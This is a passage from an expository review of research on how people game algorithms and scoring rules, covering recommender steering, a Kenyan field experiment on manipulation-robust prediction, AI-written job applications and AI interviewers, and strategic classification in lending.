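The game takes place over many steps. Users first decide how often they will accept each kind of recommendation. The platform, which has enough data to know how each type of user behaves, then chooses recommendations to maximize engagement. At every step it observes whether the user accepts and updates its estimate of her type.

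Suppose Ana gets 10 from each recommendation of calm music and 8 from each recommendation of the singer, and the platform starts with the singer. If she always accepts, she gets 8 every time. If she refuses, she gets nothing now, but the platform learns that she isn't one of the singer's devoted listeners and recommends calm music from then on. With patience β, refusing is better if

10β/(1 − β) > 8/(1 − β),

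which means that β must exceed 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, 1/(1 − β), which in Ana's case must be longer than five steps. In general, the horizon must exceed

value of the preferred item / (value of the preferred item − value of the tempting item).

If Ana is less patient, she accepts the singer every time, and the platform in effect trains her to serve its own objective. Her total loss grows with every step, but the loss per step can be small even when she would have to plan far ahead to resist. If the singer were worth 9.5 to her, she would need to plan more than 20 steps ahead, but she would lose only 0.5 a step by giving in.

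If enough other users shared Ana's preference, the platform would start with calm music and she wouldn't have to make this sacrifice. The burden therefore falls on people with less common interests. Unlike in the film example, the platform is worse off when she succeeds, because she now listens for less time.

### What a small button can do

Shirali next gives users a button that signals disinterest and takes a little effort to press. Suppose pressing it costs Ana 1, and she listens to the singer for twice as long as to calm music. When the platform recommends the singer, she can press the button and still accept just under half of the time. Her expected payoff from that first recommendation is then about 3 (half of 8, minus 1) instead of 0, and she gets calm music afterward. This is better than always accepting the singer if

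3 + 10β/(1 − β) > 8/(1 − β),

which requires β to exceed about 0.71. The horizon she needs falls from 5 steps to 3.5.

The button helps the platform identify her sooner, but she still has to refuse the singer at least half of the time. Otherwise the singer would bring in more listening than calm music would, and the platform would have no reason to switch, whatever she pressed.

The button helps because it gives users a separate way to communicate, not because pressing it takes effort. If pressing it took no effort, the required horizon would fall further, to 3 steps, and if the effort were 4, the button wouldn't help at all. A platform that wanted to make steering easier would therefore make the button easy to reach.

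Shirali extends the argument to chatbots. A therapy chatbot may keep a conversation going with emotionally validating replies that delay the person's progress. It is uncertain whether a few refusals would redirect a real system, because the work is theoretical and assumes that people know what each option is worth to them. Someone in therapy may not know which replies are helping.

### Does it help to hide the algorithm?

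When users steer an algorithm because they know how it works, hiding the rule may only make them steer it on mistaken beliefs. That leaves users with worse recommendations and platforms with data that are harder to interpret. In the music experiment, people who were told nothing used likes and dislikes more than those told that listening time counted. The first group was apparently acting on its own guesses. Cen and colleagues (2023) expect mistaken beliefs to aggravate the problems they describe, though they don't model this.

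Waizmann (2025), in *AI in Action*, finds an advantage in a different kind of secrecy. Customers know how a firm's algorithm learns, but an *opaque* algorithm hides its past data and the current business conditions from them, while a *transparent* one reveals both. The algorithm tracks how profitable each action has been under each set of conditions, usually repeating the most profitable one and occasionally trying another. Each customer deals with the firm only once and does whatever is best for herself.

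In Waizmann's example, a customer with a defective product can ask for a repair or return it. A retailer's algorithm chooses between good and poor service, and the customer sees an imperfect sign of the service quality before she decides. Good service is always more profitable under some conditions, and poor service is always more profitable under others. The table gives the payoffs for the conditions in between, with the retailer's first and the customer's second.

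| | Repair | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Good service | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Poor service | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If customers could see the quality of service perfectly, they would choose a repair when it was good and a return when it was poor. Good service would then earn the retailer 2 and poor service 1, so the algorithm would learn to provide good service.

A transparent algorithm may never learn this if the sign is imperfect. Suppose poor service has looked more profitable so far. Customers can see that in the data, so they expect poor service and dismiss any sign of good service as a fluke. They return their products even when the algorithm tries good service, which therefore earns 0, while poor service earns 1. The algorithm keeps choosing poor service, and the retailer and its customers get 1 each.

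With an opaque algorithm, customers know that service is sometimes good and sometimes poor, but not which conditions apply, so they rely on the sign they see. If the sign is accurate enough, good service earns the retailer a payoff of nearly 2 and the algorithm learns to provide it. Customers then get a payoff of nearly 3.

Waizmann proves that opacity generally gives the firm at least as much long-run profit as transparency, provided that customers can judge the firm's actions accurately and the firm has enough private information about conditions. Customers also gain on average if the policy the firm learns is good for them, as it is here. If the most profitable policy is bad for them, an algorithm that learns it more reliably may leave them worse off.

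Each customer would still rather see the data, because the data would help her choose, and only later customers would suffer if the algorithm learned less. Hiding the data therefore denies each customer a small advantage but, in favorable cases, gives her a larger one through better service.

Waizmann's result isn't evidence that secrecy prevents manipulation, because the customers in it never come back and so have no reason to influence what the algorithm learns. A regular user of a music service has that reason whether or not she can see its data. The benefit of hiding data also depends on customers being able to tell good service from poor, so a firm that does this has to make the quality of its service easy to see.

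## A field experiment in Kenya and laboratory tests of how people respond

Most results so far depend on assumptions about how people respond to a rule. Hardt and colleagues calculated what spammers would do, and Huang and colleagues simulated the borrowers on their ladder. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight instead paid 1,557 people in Kenya according to rules applied to how they used their phones. Some rules were ordinary, and others were designed to account for gaming in advance. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had tried a rule of the second kind on real people before.

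### Paying people for how they use their phones

Many Kenyans borrow through apps that calculate a credit score from the way they use their phones. Around the time of the experiment, 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan of this kind. Borrowers can manipulate these scores. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg story about a fraudster who spent several months testing a lender's algorithm with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

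Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans. With the Busara Center, a research organization in Nairobi, they built an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as calls, texts and battery level. Participants were adults who owned a smartphone and could travel to the center. The experiment ran for 27 weeks, ending in January 2020, and each week the app gave each person one of three kinds of "challenge" at random:

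- In a control week, people received a flat payment however they used their phones.
- In a simple challenge, they earned money for one behavior, for example 12 shillings for each incoming call. A shilling was worth about one US cent.
- In a complex challenge, they could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were, for example, a high-income earner. Other targets included intelligence, marital status and technical skill.

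The complex challenges came last and were the main test. The researchers randomly chose whether to calculate the payment with an ordinary rule or a manipulation-robust one, and whether to disclose the rule. People who saw the rule got its formula and a calculator with sliders. One formula started at 200 shillings, subtracted 1 for every 10 texts sent and 1 for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening, and added 5 for every 10 calls made.

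### How hard each habit is to fake

To predict gaming, the researchers had to know how hard each behavior is to change. In their model, a person has a natural level of each behavior, and moving m units away from it costs her ½cm², where c measures how hard that behavior is to change. Each extra text is more of a nuisance to her than the last, whereas every faked point costs Ana the same. If she earns β per unit, she does best by changing her behavior by β/c units.

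The researchers estimated c from the simple challenges by offering different people different amounts for the same behavior and comparing the results with control weeks. The last column of the table gives their estimates of how much a typical person would change each behavior for one cent per unit.

| Behavior | c | Weekly change for 1 cent per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
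| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Average length of a call, in seconds | 3.1 million | almost none |

The pattern is plausible because people can send a text more easily than they can get someone to call them, and an average is hard to change. Many of the individual estimates are imprecise, but the researchers could confidently rule out that payments had no effect on the behaviors they rewarded. The change was roughly proportional to the payment, consistent with the model's assumption, though people seemed to respond less to penalties.

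People also differed in how easily they could game the algorithm. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change her behavior as someone at the 10th. Self-reported technical skill explained little of this difference, since people who reported being skilled found it only 9% easier on average.

### A rule that allows for gaming

The ordinary rule came from LASSO, a standard method that chooses the weights that best fit past data and drops the less useful features. The robust rule is also a weighted sum of features, but its weights have to fit the behavior that the rule itself will cause. For a single feature, the researchers choose α and β to minimize the average of

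(y − α − β(x + γ_iβ/c))².

Here y is the amount the decision-maker would ideally pay a person, x is her natural behavior and γ_i is her gaming ability (not the retention γ of earlier models). The ordinary rule leaves out γ_iβ/c, the change in her behavior.

The decision-maker could cancel the effect of gaming by lowering the constant α if everyone had the same gaming ability, but people differ. Gaming adds γ_iβ²/c to a person's payment, so a skilled gamer can look like someone with a higher income. Because the weight β is squared, halving it reduces this distortion to a quarter.

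Suppose the best weight without gaming is 1, natural behavior and gaming ability each have a variance of 1, and gaming ability is unrelated to everything else. Suppose also that c, which measures how hard the behavior is to fake, is 1. With a weight of β, the error beyond unavoidable noise is (1 − β)² + β⁴. A weight of 1 gives an error of 1, while the best weight, about 0.59, gives 0.29. If c is 4, the best weight rises to about 0.91. The decision-maker therefore relies less on features that are easy to fake but still gets some information from them.

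How easily people can game a rule can also be informative. If the people who game most easily are the ones the decision-maker wants to reward, the robust method tends to put more weight on a feature they can fake. The hiring example had a similar exception, in which only qualified workers could manipulate.

In practice, the researchers estimated natural behavior from control weeks and c from the simple challenges. They didn't know each future participant's gaming ability, so they averaged the error over many random draws from its estimated distribution. They limited both kinds of rule to three features so that participants could understand them. The resulting rules for income paid these amounts, in cents per action:

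| Behavior | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts, sent or received | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.625 | 0.542 |

The robust rule puts much less weight on sending texts, which people can easily change, and only slightly less on making calls.

### Results with hidden and disclosed rules

The researchers measured error as the typical (root-mean-square) gap between what they paid someone and what they should have paid her given her true income, intelligence or other characteristic. The table pools all the targets.

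| Typical error, in dollars | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted if nobody games | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Predicted if disclosed | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Actual, hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Actual, disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule increased its error by 23%. Switching to the robust rule and disclosing it would increase error by only 9% compared with keeping the ordinary rule hidden. When both rules were disclosed, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the ordinary rule's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). When both were hidden, its error was 2% lower, but the evidence for a difference was weaker (p = 0.089). For income alone, the robust rule's advantage under disclosure was 5%, but the researchers had at most 90 weekly observations for each rule, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495).

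The model predicted the robust rule's error well but greatly overestimated the ordinary rule's. It may therefore be enough to know roughly which rules lead to heavy gaming and avoid them, without measuring costs precisely. The researchers also asked 171 people, mostly online workers in the United States, to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments. Their guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, a rule based on these guesses still removed most of the damage from gaming when the target was income, but made almost no difference when it was intelligence.

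The 11% advantage probably overstates what a decision-maker would gain on an arbitrary target. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) acknowledge that they favored targets for which the two rules differed enough, and that such targets tend to be more sensitive to manipulation. Phone use also predicted people's characteristics poorly, explaining about 3% of the variation in income and intelligence. The experiment therefore shows how gaming affects a weak prediction, and a lender with better data might lose more or less to gaming.

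Server failures during the experiment made uploading difficult in some weeks and forced the researchers to discard one week, and many of the rules they used contained a small calculation error. Under their final model, the median robust rule still achieved 90% of the possible improvement. The results under disclosure were similar when the researchers excluded people they had previously paid to change the same behaviors.

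The decision-maker's gain came partly at the participants' expense. With disclosed rules, the average weekly payout was $3.96 under the ordinary rule and $3.54 under the robust one. Participants probably lost less than the 42-cent difference, because gaming takes effort. In the model, half of what a person gains by gaming only makes up for that effort. An earlier version of the study, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, shows that a decision-maker can also count people's wasted effort as a loss when choosing the rule. The weights then typically shift further toward behaviors that are hard to fake, which also reduces the loss to society.

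### Why not retrain or drop the easy features?

A lender could instead wait for people to game its rule and then retrain. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with the costs they had measured in Kenya. After about four rounds of retraining, the ordinary method did nearly as well as the robust one, but further retraining made it worse. It eventually predicted intelligence less well than before any retraining, because people kept responding to each new rule.

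The lender could also exclude every feature that people can easily change. In the simulations, this reduced gaming but also discarded useful information, and sometimes left no feature that predicted the target well. Some of the most informative features in the Kenyan data, such as average battery level, were also easy to manipulate.

### What a week of calls and texts can't show

Participants in the experiment could manipulate but not improve, because making more calls doesn't raise a person's income and sending fewer texts doesn't make them more intelligent. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an early version of the paper, explicitly excludes behaviors that affect the outcome, such as studying for a test.

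This matters if the method is used in lending. Suppose Ana can easily build up her savings, and doing so makes her more likely to repay. A bank using the Kenyan method would see that savings change readily when rewarded, treat the change as gaming and probably give savings less weight, which would weaken her incentive to improve. To avoid this, the bank would have to measure how her ability to repay changes along with her savings.

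The rewards were also immediate, and participants got a new challenge each week, so effort in one week earned them nothing in the next. The experiment can't show whether people will work now for a loan they may get in a year, or whether a habit they start for money lasts after the money stops.

The weekly payouts were similar in size to a typical digital loan in Kenya, about $4.80, but people had little to gain from gaming. Under the robust income rule they earned about half a cent per call, while a one-minute call cost about 4 cents, according to the 2023 version. Given the estimated costs of gaming, a person of average gaming ability could raise her weekly payment under the ordinary income rule by only about 5 cents. People with more at stake might buy help or work at it for months, as the fraudster with 30 SIM cards did, so costs measured with small payments may not apply to them.

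Participants could leave, but the researchers didn't study exit. Their analysis leaves out weeks in which a person declined the challenge or didn't upload her data. Participants had to accept a challenge before they saw it, so they couldn't decline because they disliked that week's rule. This makes the comparison between rules fairer, but the results can't show whether a stricter rule drives people away. Many people dropped out, so the researchers recruited about 1,000 more partway through, and about 980 of the 1,557 participants were active at the end of December.

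### People who guess the rule wrong

Participants who didn't know the rule often changed their behavior in the wrong direction. Across the complex challenges with hidden rules, 61% of the estimated changes went against what the rule rewarded, and 21% did so to a statistically significant degree. When people could see the rule, 75% of the changes went in the rewarded direction. Most of the estimates are imprecise, but the difference suggests that people act on their own theories when they aren't told the rule, as the listeners in the music experiment apparently did.

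People may also misjudge how much each feature counts, a bias that Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh examine in theory and in a user study. The Kenyan cost model gives an idea of the consequences. If a person believes that a behavior earns her B per unit when it really earns β, she changes it by B/c instead of β/c and loses

(B − β)² / (2c)

compared with her best response. Suppose she thinks a text earns 1 cent when it earns half a cent. She wastes about 3.6 cents a week, but the same mistake about calls would waste only 0.3 cents. Misjudgment is most harmful to people on the behaviors they find easiest to change.

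The decision-maker may gain or lose from such mistakes. Applicants game an easily faked feature less if they underestimate its weight, but they also improve less if they underestimate the weight on a feature that reflects real ability. When people disagree about the weights, their differing beliefs add noise to the feature, as differences in gaming ability do.

Björkegren and colleagues point out that a decision-maker could reduce manipulation by making its rule vaguer, because people who dislike risk will make less effort to game a rule if they aren't sure what it rewards. But this defeats a main purpose of disclosure, which is to let people know how the decision-maker judges them. It would presumably also discourage honest effort.

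### Losses, low scores and giving up

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) also departs from the standard model in how people weigh effort against reward. Its agents follow prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains.

This could change the threshold that Ana's bank should set. In the original example, a loan is worth 10 and faking costs 0.5 a point, so people will fake up to 20 points and the bank raises its threshold from 60 to 80. Suppose applicants see the cost of faking as a loss, and a loss feels twice as bad as an equal gain feels good. Each faked point then feels like a cost of 1, so nobody will fake more than 10 points, and a threshold of 70 would be enough to keep out unqualified applicants. If the bank overestimated how much people game and still chose 80, it would lose qualified customers with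 a true ability between 60 and 70, who would give up.

Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, found that telling people about erroneous algorithmic scores moved their behavior toward those scores. In the hiring models, an employer's low expectations discourage workers only because the hiring rule gives them little reason to qualify, but this finding suggests that the score itself can change behavior. If credit scores have this effect, an undeserved low score could discourage Ana from saving even when saving would get her the loan. A lender that discloses scores might reduce this risk by also offering recourse.

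In Carlin and colleagues' laboratory test of the hiring model, however, people sometimes did more than the theory predicts. A decision-maker therefore can't correct for human behavior just by assuming that people are lazier or more easily discouraged than the standard model implies.

### Which assumptions hold up

The best-supported assumption is that people respond to what a rule rewards. Kenyan phone users did so for a few cents, and music listeners did when researchers told them how the algorithm learned. Assuming that people know the rule is reasonable only when someone explains it to them, and even then they may misjudge it. For most lenders and employers, a model in which people learn from experience or copy others is probably more realistic than one in which they calculate a best response to a published threshold.

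There is much less evidence that people plan far ahead. The music listeners seemed to plan over a few minutes, but delayed rewards didn't motivate the pupils in the school experiments. The ladder of tests assumes that people plan over many rounds, so its predictions about honest effort are less certain than the simpler prediction that people will game a rule when gaming is easy and brings an immediate reward.

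None of these experiments follows people over many rounds while leaving them free to improve, manipulate or exit. Researchers could adapt the Kenyan design to do this. They would have to keep the same rule for months, reward something that people can both fake and really improve, such as a skill, and show people the rule before they decide whether to stay. They would also have to test everyone's skill separately at the beginning and the end, including those who left, because either learning or faking could raise a score.

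## Job applications written with AI: what happens when faking becomes cheap

Björkegren and colleagues measured how hard it was for people in Kenya to fake a habit, but they had no way to make faking easier. Language models have made it easier in hiring. A letter tailored to a particular job advertisement used to take time and thought, but a language model can now write one in seconds. The best data on the effects cover 2021 to 2024, and later studies and news reports show how applicants and employers are adapting.

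### Why a tailored letter told employers something

Writing a letter doesn't make anyone a better programmer, so it changes the feature without changing the qualification. The letter can still be informative if able and willing applicants find it easier to write than others do. Economists call this *signaling*, an idea Michael Spence introduced in 1973.

Suppose a job is worth b = 10 to every applicant, and half of the applicants are able. A tailored letter raises the chance of getting the job from 10% to 40%, so it is worth 3. Writing it takes effort worth 1 for an able applicant, who quickly understands what the job involves, and 4 for a less able one. Only able applicants write it, so the employer is right to favor people who do. After subtracting effort, an able applicant gains 3 on average and a less able one gains 1, so ability is worth 2.

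Suppose AI cuts the cost of writing a tailored letter to 0.1 for everyone. All applicants then send one, and the employer can't tell them apart, so each has a 25% chance of success and an average gain of 2.4. Applicants gain more on average than before because the letters cost them so little, but greater ability no longer improves an applicant's chances.

This happens only if AI helps less able applicants enough. If it cut their cost only from 4 to 3.5, perhaps because they couldn't recognize a bad draft, they still wouldn't write the letter. According to empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill similarly argues that AI can blur the differences between applicants or make them clearer, depending on the conditions.

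### Freelancers before and after ChatGPT

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, and 2.7 million applications, from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in April 2023 the site added its own tool that writes a proposal with one click.

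Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score proposals from 0 to 18. Five of the nine criteria, which counted double, concerned tailoring, such as whether the worker had clearly read the job post. The rest covered general qualities such as clear English. Proposals that workers had copied almost word for word from their own earlier ones got no points for tailoring. The researchers also measured how long each worker took between opening the job post and applying.

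| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Price cut that helps a worker as much as a one-standard-deviation higher score | $26 | $15 |
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star job per extra point | 1.7 percentage points | none detectable |
| Average time per application | 1.47 minutes | 1.08 minutes |
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |

The "after" figure for applications per job covers the whole period since ChatGPT's release, and the others cover jobs posted from late March 2024.

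Proposal scores varied more than before, but they were a weaker sign of the effort behind a proposal. Among proposals written with the site's tool, those that took longer scored lower. Workers who spent more time on their applications were still more likely to complete the job with five stars, but employers found it harder to recognize these workers from their proposals.

Easier writing didn't save applicants time overall either. Based on the averages in the table, the applicants for each job spent a combined 43 minutes or so before ChatGPT and about 68 minutes afterward. Each application was less than half as likely to succeed, because there were more applications per job and employers filled about the same share of jobs as before. AI may not have caused the whole increase in applications, since the site may have attracted more freelancers for other reasons.

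### The simulated effect on who gets hired

These figures don't show whether employers now hire less able people, because ability isn't in the data. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model in which each worker has an ability and a cost of doing the job, and chooses a price and how much effort to put into the letter. They assumed that abler workers find this effort easier. They used the prices and effort observed before ChatGPT to infer workers' abilities and costs, and how much employers valued ability. They then simulated the same market without informative letters, leaving employers to judge workers only by price and by visible characteristics such as reputation and country.

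Compared with the market before AI, employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The most able workers' chance of being hired therefore fell by about 29% relative to that of the least able. Able workers with high costs lost the most, at 24%, because they could no longer justify their higher prices. Average pay fell by 5%, and workers' total gains fell by 4%. Employers' gains rose by less than 1%, since lower pay made up for weaker hires, and workers and employers together were no better off.

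The simulation assumes that employers learn nothing from letters, but in 2024 they still put some value on them, so it probably overstates the effect up to that point, although writing tools have improved since. It also assumes that able workers find effort easier. If some people write careful proposals mainly because they have spare time, losing the letters would matter less. Actual winning bids fell from $113 to $108, close to the simulated drop in pay, but the increase in applications could also have caused this fall.

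### When employers stop trusting letters

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same site's writing tool using eight months of data from 2023. Only members on certain paid plans had access, so the researchers could compare them with other workers. Using the tool greatly increased how closely a letter's keywords matched the job post, and people who had written generic letters before gained the most. Access may also have raised the chance that the employer replied by about 5%, but that result is fragile.

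Tailored letters became less useful to senders as they became more common. The association between tailoring and employers' replies fell by 52% overall. It fell by 70% for letters written with the tool, and also by 36% for the rest, because employers couldn't see who had used it. Some of the other workers may have used ChatGPT instead, but those who wrote their own letters probably also lost some of the benefit of doing so. Employers who had recently hired on the site reacted more strongly than those who hadn't.

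*Labor market signals* (2026) also finds that language models improve weaker applicants' letters most. This didn't lead to more interviews, because the improvement was mostly in standard parts of the letter that have little influence. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using these models placed more value on good letters written by people. This helps applicants who write their own letters only if recruiters can identify those letters, and Cui and colleagues describe current detection tools as unreliable.

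Help with writing isn't always harmful. Cui and colleagues cite research by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton in which software that mainly corrected spelling and grammar in résumés helped people get hired without making employers less satisfied. Clearer writing may have made applicants' existing skills easier to see.

Employers on Freelancer.com responded to the tool by giving workers' reputations 22% more weight when deciding whom to contact. Cui and colleagues found no change in pay or in the rates of hiring and completed jobs during the five months after the tool appeared. They suggest that work histories partly replaced the information in letters. But Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible characteristics, including reputation, explain only about 3% of the differences in ability that letters used to reveal. The two results are compatible, because employers can fill as many jobs as before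 while choosing different people.

### Acting the way an AI is supposed to like

Applicants also change how they present themselves when software assesses them. Jonas Görgen, Emanuel de Bellis and Anne-Kathrin Klesse found that people assessed by AI try to appear more analytical and less intuitive because they believe AI values this (Rotterdam School of Management, 2025). People also play down their creativity and emotional intelligence, according to the University of St. Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour*.

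This manipulation takes very little effort and depends on a guess about the rule. If the guess is wrong, both sides can lose. An employer looking for creativity may reject a creative applicant who has hidden it. Participants in Kenya made similar mistakes when they couldn't see the rule that determined their pay.

*How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior*, published by the American Association for Physician Leadership, advises employers to explain what the AI assesses, not just disclose that they use it. The researchers expect AI assessment to change candidates' behavior more often as laws such as the EU's AI Act require disclosure. An explanation should stop people from hiding their strengths by mistake, but it also shows everyone what to fake. It would probably work best when the assessment makes applicants demonstrate a quality, for example by solving an unfamiliar problem,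 rather than describe themselves.

### Do AI interviewers drive applicants away?

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested AI interviews at a company that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 67,056 applications to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The AI agent identified itself at the start, and human recruiters made all the hiring decisions.

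| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.7% | 9.7% |
| Started the job | 5.6% | 6.6% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| Accepted the offer, of those who received one | 93.6% | 92.1% |

The first three rows include people who dropped out, so any losses from refusals were smaller than the gains. The small difference in acceptance could be due to chance. About 5% of AI interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI, and the agent had technical problems in another 7%. When applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI. The AI agent called people who hadn't replied to ask which they preferred, which may have raised that figure a little.

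Recruiters also gave higher interview scores to people the AI had interviewed, so they may have been more lenient toward those applicants. This is less of a concern in Jabarian and Henkel's revised paper (2026), which finds no decline in the productivity of the people hired. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position at the recruitment company after the study ended.

The experiment is good evidence that automation doesn't necessarily drive people away. Indiana's automated welfare system did so after making benefits harder to claim, whereas the AI interviewer made applying more convenient. Applicants could talk to it as soon as they received the invitation, and Jabarian and Henkel think this may be the main reason so many chose it.

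People may react differently when an AI interview adds work. In *Better Together* (2025), an employer added a 30- to 40-minute AI interview to its normal hiring process, and only about a quarter of those invited completed it. There was no human interview of the same length for comparison, so the low completion rate may reflect the time required more than dislike of AI. Some of those who dropped out were probably not very interested in the job, in which case completing the interview signaled motivation.

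Giving applicants a choice of interviewer also affects who gets hired. In the Philippines, applicants who chose a human interviewer scored slightly higher on the English and analytical tests. According to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, offering the choice benefits companies and highly skilled applicants but disadvantages less experienced ones. Employers can also make automation more acceptable by having a manager review the AI's rejections. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites two studies in which this improved applicants' reactions to the employer.

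### Can employers make ability pay again?

An employer who no longer trusts letters can add a test. Suppose the test takes each applicant in the earlier example one unit of time and effort. If AI can't help with it, able applicants again have a 40% chance of getting the job and the others 10%. If everyone can pass it with AI, each applicant still has a 25% chance.

| Average gain of | Able applicant | Less able applicant | Value of being able |
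|---|---|---|---|
| Letters without AI | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Letters with AI | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Test that AI can't pass | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Test that AI can pass | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The first kind of test restores the reward for ability, while the second just wastes everyone's time. Even a good test is a burden if 63 people have to take it for one job. An employer could limit the test to a shortlist, but would then need another way to choose who is on it.

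Taking a test or interview in person makes it harder to get help from AI or to send someone else. This matters especially for remote jobs. In The Markup's *Hiring in an era of fake candidates, real scams and AI slop* (2026), an employer describes receiving AI-written applications and one from an impersonator after advertising a single remote position. But in-person checks also burden honest applicants, particularly those who live far away. Galdin and Silbert suggest short trial jobs, which let employers see real work. As in Horowitz and colleagues' model, a trial can keep away qualified people who don't have time for it.

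Referrals are hard to fake when the person who recommends an applicant has a reputation to lose. But they reward skill only if that person knows the applicant's work, and they leave out people without the right contacts. Relying on applicants' own reputations puts newcomers at a similar disadvantage. Galdin and Silbert's estimates imply that even before ChatGPT, a newcomer had to bid about $87 less than a highly rated worker to be equally attractive, other things being equal.

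Employers as a group may also have little reason to invest in better screening, since they lost nothing in Galdin and Silbert's simulation. But a single employer could still gain by spotting able workers its competitors overlook.

### When an AI agent sends the applications

An AI agent that finds jobs and applies on a person's behalf makes applying nearly effortless. If a job is worth 10 to someone and applying takes effort worth 0.5, applying is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 5%. If an agent cuts that effort to 0.05, a chance above 0.5% is enough. People then apply for far more jobs, which lowers everyone's chance per application and forces others to apply for more jobs too.

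Partial automation of this kind is older than ChatGPT. Galdin and Silbert couldn't record a plausible writing time for about a quarter of the applications in their data, probably because many of the workers who sent them used programs to collect job posts.

Applicants already complain about how employers handle the volume of applications. *Applicants 'ghosted' as AI floods job market* (Edmunds, 2026) reports a survey by Employment Hero, a hiring software company, in which 44% of workers said an employer had ignored them while they were looking for a job. A quarter of hiring managers said a candidate they had chosen had ignored them. The survey doesn't show how much of this is due to AI. *The job application got faster. The job search got worse* (Walker, 2026) describes how automatic rejections and advertisements for jobs that don't exist are eroding trust in the United States.

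Platforms can respond by limiting the number of applications. Freelancer.com allows free members six a month, and Cui and colleagues think its limits may explain why they saw no surge in applications after the writing tool appeared. Under a limit, applying for one job means giving up the chance to apply for another, even if an agent handles the application. An application therefore shows real interest again, though it still doesn't show ability. The limit constrains people who can pay less, since members on an $8.95 monthly plan get 100 applications.

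### The unmeasured effect on skills

None of these studies measured whether people now invest less in their skills. Galdin and Silbert keep each worker's ability fixed, and Cui and colleagues followed the market for only a few months after the tool's release. In theory, the danger is serious, because employers who can't tell who is qualified may form low expectations that become self-fulfilling, as in Coate and Loury's model. A ladder of tests wouldn't help if it relied on writing, which people can now fake with almost no effort.

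The danger is probably smaller where employers can see finished work. Galdin and Silbert estimate that more than a quarter of freelancers would have been willing to pay to be hired. They attribute this to the value of building a reputation, which their model leaves out. Skilled freelancers can still benefit from their skill by earning good reviews. People applying for a first job have no reviews, so they are likely to be hurt most when letters stop being informative.

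## A bank that foresees how applicants adapt: when both sides gain

When Ana's bank foresaw that applicants would fake their scores, it raised its threshold from 60 to 80. Its decisions became accurate again, but some qualified people had to make extra effort and nobody improved. Applicants can also gain when a bank anticipates how they will adapt, if the features the bank rewards really make people better borrowers and a loan they can't repay does them enough harm.

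### When better features don't make better borrowers

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, assume that a person who changes her features stays exactly as likely to repay as before, and that she needs more effort to look like a better risk. Under these assumptions, every rule amounts to a threshold on the probability of repayment. If a bank starts from the threshold that would be best if nobody adapted, it can become more accurate only by raising that threshold. This requires more effort from people who would have repaid anyway, so every gain in accuracy over the starting point increases the social cost.

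The table shows this for Ana's bank, assuming people's true ability is spread evenly from 0 to 100. As before, a loan is worth 10, faking costs 0.5 a point, and the bank earns 4 on a good loan and loses 10 on a bad one.

| Threshold | Wrong decisions | Average effort a qualified person needs | Bank's profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 0 | −0.4 |
| 70 | 10% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 80 | 0% | 2.5 | 1.6 |

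Raising the threshold halfway removes half the errors at a quarter of the social burden. Milli and colleagues think such a compromise is often better than maximum accuracy. One of their examples is an aid organization after a natural disaster. The people most in need can hardly change their features, so a demanding rule would be cruel, but a lenient one would let people who fake need use up scarce supplies. They also suggest raising a threshold gradually, because people take time to learn how to game a new rule. Self-published romance authors, for instance, used private chat groups to exchange tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations.

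The social cost can also be higher for one group than another. If each point took one group 50% more effort, its qualified members would need an extra 0.3 units of effort on average at a threshold of 70 and an extra 1.25 at 80. Milli and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 301,536 credit scores that Liu and colleagues used for their hiring model. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did, so raising the threshold widened the gap in effort between the two groups. Milli and colleagues used real scores but had to assume how much effort each point took.

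Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the social cost might be acceptable if a rule led unqualified people to improve, but their model rules out such improvement. They also leave unqualified people out of the social cost, partly because a loan can harm someone who later defaults. Both points matter for whether applicants can gain.

### When people want the right answer

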